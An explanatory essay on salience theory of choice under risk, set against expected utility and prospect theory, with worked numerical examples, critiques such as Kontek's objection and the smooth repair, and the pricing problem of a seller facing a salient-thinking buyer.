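# Salience theory of choice under risk, and how to price and contract with a buyer it describes

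## Choice under risk and the seller's problem

Salience theory is a behavioural-economics account of how people choose between options whose payoffs depend on chance. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, proposed that people attend most to the payoffs that differ most from what the alternative would have paid, and give those payoffs more weight than their probabilities warrant. The theory has mainly been used to explain the choices of gamblers, investors and shoppers, but it also raises the question of what prices and contracts a seller should offer such customers. Salience theory was developed in response to two older theories of choice under risk, and the seller's question has a textbook answer for customers who weigh outcomes in the standard way.

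### Expected value and expected utility

In economics, a lottery is a list of money payoffs with known probabilities. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise is a lottery. A guaranteed $20 is also a lottery. A lottery's expected value is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability, so the ticket's expected value is 0.05 × $100 = $5. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, traces the practice of judging a gamble's attractiveness by its expected value to Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat in the seventeenth century. Economists call a person who ranks lotteries by expected value risk-neutral.

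Most people are not risk-neutral, as Nicholas Bernoulli illustrated in 1728 with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays the player $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds 50 cents to the expected value (half of $1, a quarter of $2, an eighth of $4), so the total is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Even if the game is capped at a million tosses, its expected value is still $500,000.

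Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently solved this problem by averaging the utility of the payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves. Suppose a person assigns utility u(x) to each payoff x and ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of p × u(x) over all outcomes. If u rises more and more slowly as x grows, the coin game's enormous payoffs add little to this sum. Machina calculates that a person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility would value the game at about $9. This is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the lottery.

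The shape of u determines a person's attitude to risk. If u(x) = √x, a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. A sure $25 has the same utility, so the certainty equivalent is $25, while the lottery's expected value is $50. This person is risk-averse, meaning she would always rather have a lottery's expected value than the lottery. She is risk-averse because u is concave (each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before). With the convex function u(x) = x², the certainty equivalent is about $71 and the person is risk-loving.

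Whatever the shape of u, the sum weights the utility of each outcome by its actual probability. This is equivalent to a condition on choices called the independence axiom, which requires that a person who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefer a mixture of A with any third lottery C to the same mixture of B with C. Suppose she prefers $30 for sure to a 50% chance of $80. Now suppose she must choose before a coin toss, and gets her chosen option on heads and nothing on tails. She is then choosing between a 50% chance of $30 and a 25% chance of $80, and the axiom requires her to stay with the $30.

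Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, reconstructs Paul Samuelson's classic 1952 defence of the independence axiom. Suppose a buyer prefers A to B and must choose which of them she receives if a coin lands heads, with the payoff on tails fixed. If the coin lands tails, her choice makes no difference, so she can ignore tails when choosing. If it lands heads, she faces the choice between A and B that she had already settled. Heads and tails cannot both occur, so the payoff on one side cannot make the payoff on the other better or worse, in the way that butter improves bread. The argument is hard to fault as advice, but the axiom describes behaviour less well. People break it in a regular pattern, the Allais paradox, and Machina reports three experiments in which written arguments for and against expected utility produced no predominant swing towards it.

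### Lottery tickets and insurance

An older puzzle comes from everyday behavior. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage pointed out that the same people buy lottery tickets and insurance. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and gives a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million. Its expected value is $1, so the buyer pays $1 more than that to take on risk. Suppose the same buyer also pays $150 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $10,000. The expected loss is $100, so she pays $50 more than that to avoid risk. A concave u can explain the insurance but not the ticket, and a convex u can explain only the ticket.

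Friedman and Savage answered with a utility curve that is concave at low levels of wealth and convex at higher ones. An insured loss would move the buyer down through the concave part, while a jackpot would move her up into the convex part. They anticipated the objection that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before gambling, and replied that people need only behave as if they did, so the theory should be judged only by its predictions. Four years later Harry Markowitz, a former student of Friedman's, pointed out a problem with those predictions. A person whose wealth was already in the convex part should be eager for large even-money bets, but such people are rarely seen. It therefore seems wrong to tie the love of risk to how rich a person is.

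### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, from 1979, makes two changes to expected utility. People value gains and losses measured from a reference point (usually what they have now) instead of final wealth. They also multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory the form that economists now mostly use, cumulative prospect theory, and estimated it from the choices of 25 graduate students. A computer showed each student a lottery beside seven sure amounts, asked for a preference in each case, and then repeated the exercise with seven more closely spaced amounts to pin down the certainty equivalent. The median answers for lotteries with $100 at stake were these:

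| Lottery | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the entire fourfold pattern, though they were somewhat inconsistent from one choice to the next. The first and third rows correspond to buying a lottery ticket and buying insurance, and the explanation does not involve wealth.

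Part of the explanation is the value function. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates make a gain of x worth x^0.88, so that value flattens slightly as gains grow, and make a loss weigh 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. The larger part is the weighting curve,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is a number estimated from the choices: 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses at the median. At γ = 1 the formula returns the probability itself. At 0.61 it turns a 1% chance into a weight of about 5.5% and a 5% chance into about 13%, while a 50% chance shrinks to 42% and a 95% chance to 79%. The curve is steep near impossibility and near certainty, and fairly flat in between. (It is an approximation. With the median parameters, a 5% chance of $100 comes out at about $10, where the students said $14.)

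The word "cumulative" refers to a fix for applying the curve to each outcome separately. If a person did that, ten different prizes just under $10, each with a 5% chance, would carry a combined weight of about 1.3, more than the weight of 1 on a certain outcome. She would then prefer that lottery to a 50% chance of $10, although the latter is better. Cumulative prospect theory avoids this by ranking a lottery's gains from best to worst. The weight on a gain is w(probability of doing at least this well) minus w(probability of doing strictly better). For a lottery that pays $100 with probability 5%, $50 with probability 45% and nothing otherwise, the weight on $100 is w(0.05), or 0.13, and the weight on $50 is w(0.50) − w(0.05), or 0.29. The theory weights losses the same way, starting from the worst.

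That calculation values each lottery on its own, and salience theory disputes this approach. Once γ and the reference point are fixed, a lottery has the same value whether the alternative is a sure $5, a sure $50 or another gamble. The curve also gives a 1% chance of a lottery's best outcome the same weight whether that outcome is a fortune or a few dollars. The value doesn't depend on whether the two options are decided by one coin or two, although that determines which pairs of payoffs can occur together. Context can enter earlier, when a person frames the problem and settles on a reference point, but Tversky and Kahneman write that "no formal theory of framing is available", and a reference point that moves whenever the data require it does not predict much.

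### The seller's problem

Suppose a seller has a single good, which costs nothing to supply, and faces a buyer who is described by salience theory and values the good at v. The simplest offer is a posted price t, which the buyer either pays or refuses. The seller could instead offer a random price. If v is $20, he might propose a coin toss in which the good is free on heads and costs $40 on tails. The buyer has to commit before the toss, since otherwise she would take the free good on heads and walk away on tails, and the seller would earn nothing.

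In economics, a mechanism is the full set of offers and rules that a seller commits to. The Nobel Prize organisation's *Popular information* describes it more generally as a rule that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages the participants might send. Any mechanism must satisfy a participation constraint. The buyer can always walk away, which is worth zero to her, so she must value the offer at zero or more.

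A second constraint appears when the buyer has private information, typically because she knows v and the seller does not. Suppose v is $10 or $30 with equal probability, and the seller posts a menu with two items: a 50% chance of delivery for $5, meant for the low-value buyer, and certain delivery at a higher price, meant for the high-value buyer. Each kind of buyer must prefer the item designed for her, which is called an incentive constraint. A risk-neutral buyer with v = $30 would gain 0.5 × 30 − 5 = $10 from the $5 item, so certain delivery must leave her at least $10, and its price cannot exceed $20. Because of this constraint, the menu earns only $12.50 on average, less than the $15 the seller would earn on average from a posted price of $30, which sells half the time.

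The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in the scientific background to that year's economics prize, credits Leonid Hurwicz with introducing incentive compatibility in 1972 and describes the revelation principle, developed in the following years, as a great simplification. In a direct mechanism, the buyer reports her value v, and a rule turns her report into a chance of delivery and a payment. According to the principle, whatever a seller can achieve with an elaborate scheme, he can also achieve with a direct mechanism in which the buyer does best by reporting truthfully. If a buyer with a value of $30 would have played the elaborate scheme in a certain way, the seller can write the rule so that a report of $30 leads to the same result as playing that way. He therefore needs to search only among direct mechanisms.

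If the buyer is risk-neutral and the seller knows her value v, the seller can do no better than post a price of v. Under any mechanism, random or not, the buyer gets the good with some probability q and pays some average amount T. She takes part only if qv − T ≥ 0, so T is at most qv, which is at most v, the revenue from the posted price. The coin toss between $0 and $40 also earns $20 on average. If the buyer is averse to risk in money, the toss earns less, because the seller must lower the average price to get her to accept it.

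In *Gacha Game*, a study of video games that sell prizes by chance, Gan (2023) calls this case trivial and uses it as a benchmark for that reason. When the seller already knows v, he has no hidden types to sort, so any revenue above v has to come from the way the buyer treats probabilities. The proof uses the average payment both as what the seller receives and as what the buyer thinks she is giving up. For a buyer who follows cumulative prospect theory, these amounts differ. If the price is t with probability p and zero otherwise, the seller collects pt on average, but the buyer feels a loss of λ × w(p) × t, where w(p) is the weight she gives to probability p and λ measures how much more heavily losses weigh than gains. Gan also forbids negative prices, so the seller can never pay the buyer. Many jurisdictions would count such payments as gambling, which is either illegal or needs a licence.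 Without the restriction, a seller could in theory extract unlimited profit from a buyer who weights probabilities this way.

In salience theory, the buyer's weights also differ from the probabilities, but for a different reason. Suppose the buyer is again choosing between keeping $2 and spending it on a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million. If the ticket wins, the buyer compares $1 million with $2; if it loses, the buyer compares nothing with $2. The first contrast is far more striking, so the buyer focuses on it and gives winning a weight well above one in a million. Bordalo and colleagues formalize this with a salience function, which scores each state (here, winning or losing) by the payoffs the two options give in it. Under their theory, a small probability doesn't get extra weight merely for being small. If the prize were $3 with the same chance of winning, the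 contrast between nothing and $2 would be more striking than the contrast between $3 and $2, and the buyer would give winning less weight than its probability.

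## How salience turns payoffs into decision weights

In Bordalo and colleagues' 2012 model, a choice begins with a list of states (the joint outcomes of the options compared) and their probabilities. Suppose the choice is between a ticket with a 5% chance of $400 and $20 for sure. The ticket either wins, giving payoffs (400, 20) with probability 5%, or loses, giving (0, 20) with probability 95%. The person scores each state for salience, ranks the states by score, and shifts weight towards those at the top. Bordalo and colleagues call this person a "local thinker", though many later papers use the term "salient thinker".

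Apart from the weights, her valuation is ordinary. She counts payoffs as gains or losses from zero, and in most of the 2012 paper an extra dollar is worth the same to her however much she has already won. Her utility function is then linear, so any aversion to risk, or taste for it, has to come from the weights.

### Scoring the states

The salience function σ(x, y) applies to a state in which one option pays x and the other pays y. Bordalo and colleagues require it to be continuous and bounded, and to have three other properties.

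Ordering makes wider contrasts more salient. If the interval between the two payoffs in one state lies inside the interval for another, the state with the wider interval scores higher, so (0, 20) scores above (5, 15). Diminishing sensitivity makes a given contrast fade as the amounts grow: when both payoffs are positive, adding the same sum to each lowers the score. A gap of $20 is more striking between $5 and $25 than between $1,005 and $1,025, much as one more candle is easier to notice in a dark room than in a bright one. Reflection carries the ranking over to losses. If one pair of gains is more salient than another pair, it stays more salient when all four payoffs change sign. (Köster, in *Salience Effects in Economic Choice*, settles for a weaker reflection property that compares only pairs with the same gap, because data on choices cannot identify the full one.)

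The 2012 paper illustrates these properties with the function

σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + a),

where a is a positive constant. Bordalo and colleagues use a = 0.1 as a reference value that fits their experiments, though they don't call it a formal calibration. With that value the losing state scores 20/20.1, or about 0.995, and the winning state scores 380/420.1, or about 0.905. So the loss is more salient, although the gap in the winning state is nineteen times as large. The function roughly measures the gap as a share of the two payoffs' sum, and when one payoff is zero that share is close to 100% for almost any other payoff.

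This comparison depends on the specific salience formula. Neither interval contains the other, and the gaps differ in size, so another function that also satisfies ordering and diminishing sensitivity could make the win more salient. Some of the model's other predictions follow from those properties alone.

### From scores to weights

The person now ranks the states. The most salient state has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on; states with equal scores share a rank, and the numbering has no gaps. Each step down the ranking multiplies a state's odds by a factor δ between 0 and 1. If state s has probability π(s) and rank k(s), its decision weight is

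π(s) × δ^k(s) / Σ π(r) × δ^k(r),

where the sum runs over all states r and makes the weights add up to 1. At δ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities. As δ approaches 0, only the top-ranked state counts. Bordalo and colleagues treat δ as a rough measure of how many aspects of a choice a person can attend to at once, and their reference value is 0.7.

For the ticket, the losing state has rank 1 and contributes 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The winning state has rank 2 and contributes 0.05 × 0.7² = 0.0245. The win's decision weight is its share of the total, 0.0245/0.6895, or about 0.036, which is below its probability of 0.05. She therefore values the ticket at about $14 and keeps the $20, although the ticket's expected value is also $20.

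There is a shortcut for choices between two options. The example function gives a state the same score whichever option comes first, so both options share one ranking and the normalising sum cancels. A salient thinker then prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 if

Σ π(s) × δ^k(s) × [v(x₁(s)) − v(x₂(s))] > 0,

where x₁(s) and x₂(s) are the two payoffs in state s and v is her value function, here simply the money amount. For the ticket against the $20, the losing state contributes 0.665 × (−20) = −13.30 and the winning state 0.0245 × 380 = 9.31. The total is negative, so she refuses the ticket. A state in which both options pay the same contributes nothing to this sum, however likely it is.

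Adding $2,080 to every payoff makes the choice one between $2,100 for sure and a gamble that pays $2,480 with probability 5% and $2,080 otherwise. She still stands to gain $380 or lose $20 compared with the sure amount, with the same chances. But the winning state now has a salience of 380/4,580.1, about 0.083, and the losing state only 20/4,180.1, about 0.005. The win therefore has rank 1, which raises its weight to 0.035/0.5005, about 0.07. She values the gamble at about $2,108, so she takes it, as most participants did in Bordalo and colleagues' experiment with this pair of options.

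Both scores fell when the stakes rose, but the score of the loss fell much further. Diminishing sensitivity requires each score to fall but does not determine which falls faster. Bordalo and colleagues therefore add a property they call convexity, which means that diminishing sensitivity weakens at higher payoffs. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster point out in *Salience and Skewness Preferences* that convexity is not quite enough for the result Bordalo and colleagues draw from it. They replace convexity with a stricter condition, the decreasing level effect, which requires that raising both payoffs in a state by a dollar cut its salience by a smaller percentage when those payoffs are larger. The example function meets this condition, as do nearly all the salience functions in the literature.

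### Rare outcomes and large distortions

The factor δ does not depend on probability. A step down the ranking costs a state the same proportion of its odds whether the state is a coin toss or a one-in-a-thousand event. Bordalo and colleagues' Proposition 1 follows from this. Let ω be a state's decision weight divided by its probability, so that ω is above 1 for an overweighted state and below 1 for an underweighted one. For the original ticket, ω is about 0.71 for the win and 1.015 for the loss. Now raise the state's probability π by a small proportion h, and shrink the other probabilities so that their odds against each other stay the same. Then ω changes by

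−h × π/(1 − π) × ω × (ω − 1).

This is negative if ω is above 1 and positive if ω is below 1, so ω moves towards 1 either way. The probability-weighted average of ω across states is always 1. A nearly certain state makes up nearly all of that average, so its ω must be close to 1, whereas the ω of a rare state can be far from 1.

With two states and δ = 0.7, a win gets these weights:

| Probability of winning | Weight if the win is more salient | Weight if the loss is more salient |
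|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 58.8% | 41.2% |
| 95% | 96.4% | 93.0% |

At low probabilities the weights in the last two columns differ by a factor of about two, and at 95% they are nearly equal. Cumulative prospect theory does not underweight a small chance of a lottery's best prize, as the last column does. It overweights such chances, and by much more than salience theory does here, treating a 1% chance as 5.5%. A salient thinker choosing between a sure amount and a ticket with one prize can never multiply a probability by more than 1/δ, which is 1.43 here. Distortions can be larger when there are more states, because a state can then rank several places above the others.

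### Where the states come from

The list of states is obvious when one option is a sure amount, but when both are gambles, it depends on how the gambles are linked. In an example from Bordalo and colleagues, one lottery pays $10 or $5 and another pays $7 or $9, with even chances in each. If two separate coins decide them, the four states are (10, 7), (10, 9), (5, 7) and (5, 9). If one coin decides both, there may be only two, such as (10, 7) and (5, 9). A salient thinker can rank the lotteries differently in the two cases, even though each lottery has the same payoffs and odds in both.

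Many classic experiments didn't tell participants how the lotteries were linked. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people then treat the lotteries as independent, so that any payoff of one can occur alongside any payoff of the other. They reason that attention goes to the starkest differences unless the description explicitly rules them out. They have some evidence for this psychological assumption. For one pair of lotteries, participants who saw a full list of independent states chose much like those who saw no list.

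Two states with the same pair of payoffs have the same score and share a rank, so the number of states listed does not by itself affect the weights. For example, describing the ticket's 95% chance of nothing as two separate 47.5% chances of nothing leaves the weight on every payoff unchanged.

### Kontek's objection

Ranks change abruptly, and so do the weights that depend on them. If we gradually add the same amount to every payoff in the earlier choice between the ticket and a sure $20, the loss ranks as most salient until the addition reaches about $1.06, when the win overtakes it. With $1.00 added, the salient thinker values the gamble at about $15.21, against a sure $21. With $1.10 added, she values it at about $29.07, against a sure $21.10, so ten more cents in every state raise her valuation by nearly $14.

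Kontek (2016), in *A critical note on Salience Theory of choice under risk*, argued that such switches are a serious flaw. For some ranges of probabilities, a lottery has no certainty equivalent. The model also violates monotonicity, the requirement that improving a lottery should make it more valuable. Kontek traces these problems to the model's switching between valuation formulas. Each ranking of the states has its own formula, so the number of formulas grows rapidly with the number of states.

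Both failures appear with the reference values δ = 0.7 and a = 0.1. The salient thinker chooses between a sure amount and a ticket with a 1% chance of $400. If the sure amount is below about $4.42, the win is more salient and she values the ticket at $5.69, so she takes the ticket. Above $4.42, the loss is more salient and she values the ticket at $2.81, so she takes the money. At $4.42, the two states are equally salient, so the weights equal the probabilities and she values the ticket at $4.00, less than the money. As the sure amount rises, her valuation drops from above it to below it without ever equalling it. The same happens for any chance of winning between about 0.8% and 1.6%.

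The *Online Appendix* to the 2012 paper had already acknowledged, in a footnote, that neither formula may apply for some lotteries. It attributes this to the jumps in the ranking and uses the switching point, here $4.42, as the lowest price at which she would sell the ticket. Oddly, the switching point is the same for a 0.8% chance and a 1.5% chance, so nearly doubling her chance of winning adds nothing to her price. The appendix calls this price monotonic, and for a ticket with a single prize it at least never falls when the chance of winning rises.

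With more payoffs, improving a lottery can lower its certainty equivalent. For the salient thinker, a ticket with a 5% chance of $400 has a certainty equivalent of $14.21. If the organiser gives half of the losing tickets a consolation prize of ten cents, this falls to $11.82. The losing tickets now form two states, one paying nothing and one paying ten cents, and both are more salient than the win. The $400 therefore moves from second to third in the salience ranking, and its weight is discounted by another factor of 0.7. The ten-cent difference causes the drop, since splitting the losing tickets has no effect when both halves pay the same.

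Bordalo and colleagues also anticipated this problem. They wrote in 2012 that splitting a state and slightly altering its payoffs could have a large effect on choice, and that in problems with many states the model gives effectively no weight to those that are slightly less salient. They kept the ranking because it makes the algebra easy and because, they say, none of their results depends on the jumps. That defence is reasonable when the aim is to explain choices between simple lotteries that an experimenter has fixed in advance. It is much weaker when a seller designs the lottery, because a seller searching for the most profitable offer will seek out any point where ten cents adds $14 of perceived value.

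### The smooth version

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's repair is to drop the ranks and use the salience scores themselves. A state's weight becomes

π(s) × σ(s) / Σ π(r) × σ(r),

where σ(s) is short for the score of the two payoffs in state s. When payoffs vary continuously, integrals take the place of the sums. Köster writes the corresponding rule for two options: she prefers the lottery paying x to the lottery paying y if the sum of π × (x − y) × σ(x, y) over all states is positive. A small change in a payoff now produces a small change in its score, and therefore in its weight.

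Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster prove that in this version every lottery with a finite expected value has exactly one certainty equivalent, which rises whenever the lottery improves in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another in this sense if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding any amount, and a strictly higher chance for some amounts.

The idea of the proof is short. Compare a lottery with a sure amount c. The lottery is worth exactly c when the sum of

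π × (x − c) × σ(x, c)

over its payoffs x is zero. Now raise c. For a payoff above c, the advantage x − c shrinks, and by the ordering property its salience shrinks too. For a payoff below c, the shortfall grows and becomes more salient. Every term in the sum therefore falls as c rises. The sum is positive when c lies below all the payoffs and negative when c lies above them, so it passes through zero once and only once. That crossing is the certainty equivalent. Raising a payoff x raises its term for the same reasons, which pushes the crossing to a higher c.

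The argument fails with ranks because a state's rank depends on the other states. Giving ten cents to some losing tickets changed the factor on the $400, although the $400 itself had not changed. In the smooth version, each payoff enters the sum separately, and the denominator that links the payoffs drops out of the comparison with c.

With a = 0.1, the smooth version gives sensible values for the troublesome tickets. The 1% chance of $400, which had no certainty equivalent, now has one of about $4.02. Adding the ten-cent consolation prize now raises the value of the 5% ticket from about $18.41 to $18.54.

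The theorem also requires salience to stay above some positive minimum. Together with the upper bound on salience, this keeps a lottery's value within fixed limits whatever the alternative is, which the proof needs when payoffs have no largest or smallest value. The example function violates this requirement because |x − y| is zero when the two options pay the same. Such a state would get no weight, and if the options paid the same in every state, the formula would divide zero by zero.

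The 2012 paper by Bordalo and colleagues contains a remedy. It suggested that the odds between two states could depend smoothly on the difference between their scores, which amounts to weighting each state by π × δ^(−σ). With the example function, δ^(−σ) lies between 1 and 1/δ, so it never comes near zero, and it inherits ordering and diminishing sensitivity from σ. It can therefore serve as the salience function in Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's formula, with δ still measuring how strongly salience distorts the weights.

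The smooth version is less general than the rank-based one. The rank-based weights depend only on the order of the states by salience, so any prediction that follows from that order holds for every salience function that produces it. The smooth weights also depend on how much more salient one state is than another, so two functions that rank all states identically can give different weights. Anyone using the smooth version to calculate a price has to choose between such functions.

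### What the theory leaves open

All of these calculations assume that the person compares exactly the options on offer. Economists call the options someone actively compares her consideration set, and Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that it may differ from what is available. She may discard an obviously inferior option before looking closely at any payoffs, or include something she can't have because the situation reminds her of it. When she prices a lottery on its own, they suppose she compares it with having nothing.

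The model needs an extra rule about behaviour to avoid absurd results. Suppose one roll of a die decides two lotteries. The first pays the number shown, and the second pays one more than the number shown, except that a six pays 1. When the die shows six, the lotteries pay 6 and 1, and this large difference might lead a salient thinker to prefer the first, although both pay each amount from 1 to 6 with equal probability. Bordalo and colleagues assume that she notices this and discards one of the two before she evaluates anything. That assumption is sensible, but it does not follow from the salience function. They leave a theory of the consideration set to future work. A seller would want such a theory, because an offer can look quite different to a buyer who compares it with a rival's price than to one who compares it with walking away.

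With three or more options, it is not obvious what each payoff should be compared with. The *Online Appendix* proposes the average payoff of the other options in the same state. A state can then be highly salient for one lottery but not for the others, so each lottery needs its own ranking of states, and adding a third option can reverse the preference between the first two. Under this rule, a salient thinker can also choose a lottery that pays less than another in every state, as Bakó and Neszveda (2020) show with a set of four lotteries in *The Achilles' heel of Salience theory and a way to fix it*. A later review, *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2021), uses the average over all the options, including the one being evaluated, so a state can have different salience scores for the two options even in a pairwise choice.

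Pairwise choices can't always be combined into one overall ranking either, because they can run in a circle. The appendix describes how this happens, and small stakes are enough with δ = 0.7 and a = 0.1. Suppose the options are a 75% chance of 50 cents, an independent 7.5% chance of $5, and 35 cents for sure. When the salient thinker compares the $5 gamble with the sure 35 cents, the $5 prize stands out, so she values the gamble at about 52 cents and takes it. When she compares the 50-cent gamble with the sure 35 cents, the chance of getting nothing stands out, so she values the gamble at about 34 cents and takes the sure money. Yet when she compares the two gambles directly, she chooses the 50-cent one.

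Lanzani (2023), in *Correlation Made Simple*, shows that this possibility is built into theories of this type. Lanzani works out axioms for salience theory, a task the 2012 paper had left for later, and finds that transitivity is the standard axiom to relax if choices are to depend on how lotteries are correlated. (Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.)

The three basic properties also don't determine whether a loss is more salient than a gain. This matters for Paul Samuelson's famous bet, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, which many people decline. Under the example function, winning $200 is slightly more salient than losing $100, so salience makes the bet more attractive. To decline it at δ = 0.7, a person would have to weigh losses more than 2/0.7, or about 2.9, times as heavily as gains, which is above Tversky and Kahneman's median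 estimate of 2.25. The appendix suggests adding a property that the original model did not have, which is that losses are more salient than gains of the same size. If this makes the $100 loss more salient than the $200 gain, someone with δ = 0.7 declines the bet if they weigh losses more than 1.4 times as heavily as gains, a threshold below the median estimate.

Things other than payoffs also attract attention. The 2012 paper leaves out past experience and details of presentation, such as font colour. In their review, Bordalo and colleagues add surprise, which is contrast with what a person remembers as normal, and prominence, which is how visible or easily remembered something is. Someone buying water at an airport for the first time may focus on the price because it is far above what she usually pays, even if every shop in the terminal charges the same.

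Finally, the model assumes that people know the probabilities, so it does not cover ambiguity, where the odds are unknown. A prize draw whose organiser keeps the odds secret falls outside the model unless one assumes that buyers have settled on odds of their own. The 2012 paper names ambiguity as a direction for future work.

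## Why people buy lottery tickets and insurance

Friedman and Savage asked why the same person pays extra both to take on one risk and to get rid of another. Salience theory can explain this with a linear utility function. A salient thinker takes a gamble when its gain stands out more than its loss, and rare, large gains tend to stand out.

### When a gamble beats its expected value

Suppose she can have x dollars for sure, or a gamble that pays g dollars more than x with probability π and l dollars less than x otherwise. The gamble's expected value is also x, so π × g = (1 − π) × l. In the rank-based model she takes the gamble if

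π × δ^k(gain) × g > (1 − π) × δ^k(loss) × l,

where k(gain) and k(loss) are the salience ranks of the two states. The money terms on the two sides are equal, so they cancel and leave only the powers of δ. Bordalo and colleagues conclude that for any δ below 1 she takes the gamble exactly when the gain is more salient than the loss. The size of δ affects how much she would pay for the gamble, but not whether she prefers it to its expected value.

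If the loss l stays fixed while π varies, the gain must be l × (1 − π)/π to keep the expected value at x. At a 1% chance of winning, the gain is 99 times the loss, and at 50% the two are equal. As π rises, the gain shrinks, so by the ordering property it becomes less salient, while the salience of the loss stays the same. At 50%, the states (x + l, x) and (x − l, x) have the same gap, so diminishing sensitivity makes the loss more salient. So if there is a probability at which she switches from taking the gamble to refusing it, it is below one half.

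Bordalo and colleagues say that the gain is always more salient when π is close to zero. Strictly, this needs a little more than their basic properties, because a bounded salience function could level off before the gain caught up with the loss. Under their example function the gain does catch up, and the threshold is

π* = (x + a/2 − l) / (2x + a − l).

She overweights the probability of winning when π is below π* and underweights it when π is above π*. A graph of her decision weights against π looks much like the weighting curve of cumulative prospect theory. Prospect theory assumes that curve, whereas salience theory derives it from the salience of the payoffs, so π* changes with x.

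### Tickets, insurance and the fourfold pattern

Suppose a ticket with a one-in-10,000 chance of winning $1 million costs $100, its expected value. With the reference values δ = 0.7 and a = 0.1, winning has a salience of 0.9998 and losing 0.9990. Winning is slightly more salient, so its weight rises to about 1.43 in 10,000, and a salient thinker would pay up to about $143 for the ticket.

The same person also faces a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million and can insure against it. She can either pay the premium for sure or take a gamble in which she loses $1 million or nothing. Each payoff is the negative of one in the ticket example, and the example salience function ignores signs, so the state in which she loses $1 million now stands out. That state also gets a weight of 1.43 in 10,000, so she would pay up to about $143 to insure against an expected loss of $100. She buys both the ticket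 and the insurance, even though an extra dollar is always worth the same to her.

The general argument uses ω, a state's decision weight divided by its probability. A salient thinker values a gamble at its expected value plus the covariance between ω and the payoffs, which is positive when the overweighted states have the higher payoffs. By the reflection property, reversing the sign of every payoff leaves the salience ranking of the states unchanged, so each ω stays the same and the covariance changes sign. Someone who avoids a gamble over gains therefore seeks its mirror image over losses. Together with the threshold π*, this gives the fourfold pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found among their students.

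Bordalo and colleagues call the exact reversal a knife-edge property because it requires a linear value function. If each additional dollar lost hurts more than the last, people have a separate reason to prefer a moderate, certain loss. This may help explain why Susan Laury and Charles Holt found in 2005 that risk attitudes reverse only partly between gains and losses, and less when the stakes are large.

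The theory is better at predicting the direction of these choices than their size. In the insurance example from the introduction to choice under risk, the buyer faces a 1% chance of losing $10,000. At a fair premium of $100, the disaster has a salience of 0.980, but losing nothing instead of $100 has a salience of 0.999, so a salient thinker with the reference values refuses even fair insurance. This happens because payoffs of zero are highly salient when a is as small as 0.1. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, while a salient thinker with the reference values would value it at about $3.55, less than its expected value of $5. Matching the $14 would take an a above 5 and a δ of about 0.32.

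### The 35-problem experiment

Because π* depends on x, salience theory predicts that adding the same amount to every payoff will make people more willing to gamble, provided that diminishing sensitivity weakens at higher payoffs, as it does under the example function. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with 35 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value. The loss was always $20. The sure amount was $20, $100, $400, $2,100 or $10,500, and the chance of winning was 1%, 5%, 20%, 33%, 40%, 50% or 67%. Each participant made about five of the choices, and every choice received at least 70 responses.

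With a = 0.1, the formula for π* gives these thresholds:

| Sure amount | Chance of winning below which a salient thinker gambles |
|---|---|
| $20 | 0.25% |
| $100 | 44.4% |
| $400 | 48.7% |
| $2,100 | 49.8% |
| $10,500 | 49.95% |

The responses broadly followed the predictions. At every level of the sure amount, fewer people gambled as the chance of winning rose, with a large drop around 50%. When the chance of winning was below 50%, more people gambled as the sure amount rose. With a 5% chance of winning, 80% of participants chose a sure $20 over a gamble for $400, but 65% chose a gamble that paid either $2,480 or $2,080 over a sure $2,100. For chances between 20% and 40%, the share who gambled rose from around 10% at the lowest sure amount to around 50%.

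That last figure also shows that the model fits only roughly. If everyone had the same salience function and made no mistakes, the table implies that nearly everyone would gamble at a 20% chance once the sure amount reaches $100, but about half still refused at higher stakes. People may differ in what they find salient, or choose partly at random, but the model does not specify either. Bordalo and colleagues describe the experiment as "not a formal test" of their theory.

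They do argue that the result counts against prospect theory as economists usually calibrate it. The weighting curve doesn't depend on the stakes, so the theory can account for people refusing the gamble at $20 only if the value function flattens quickly as gains grow, making the value of $400 much less than twenty times the value of $20. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate, x^0.88, is too close to a straight line. Combined with their weighting curve, it gives a 5% chance of $400 a value of about $40, twice the sure amount that most participants preferred.

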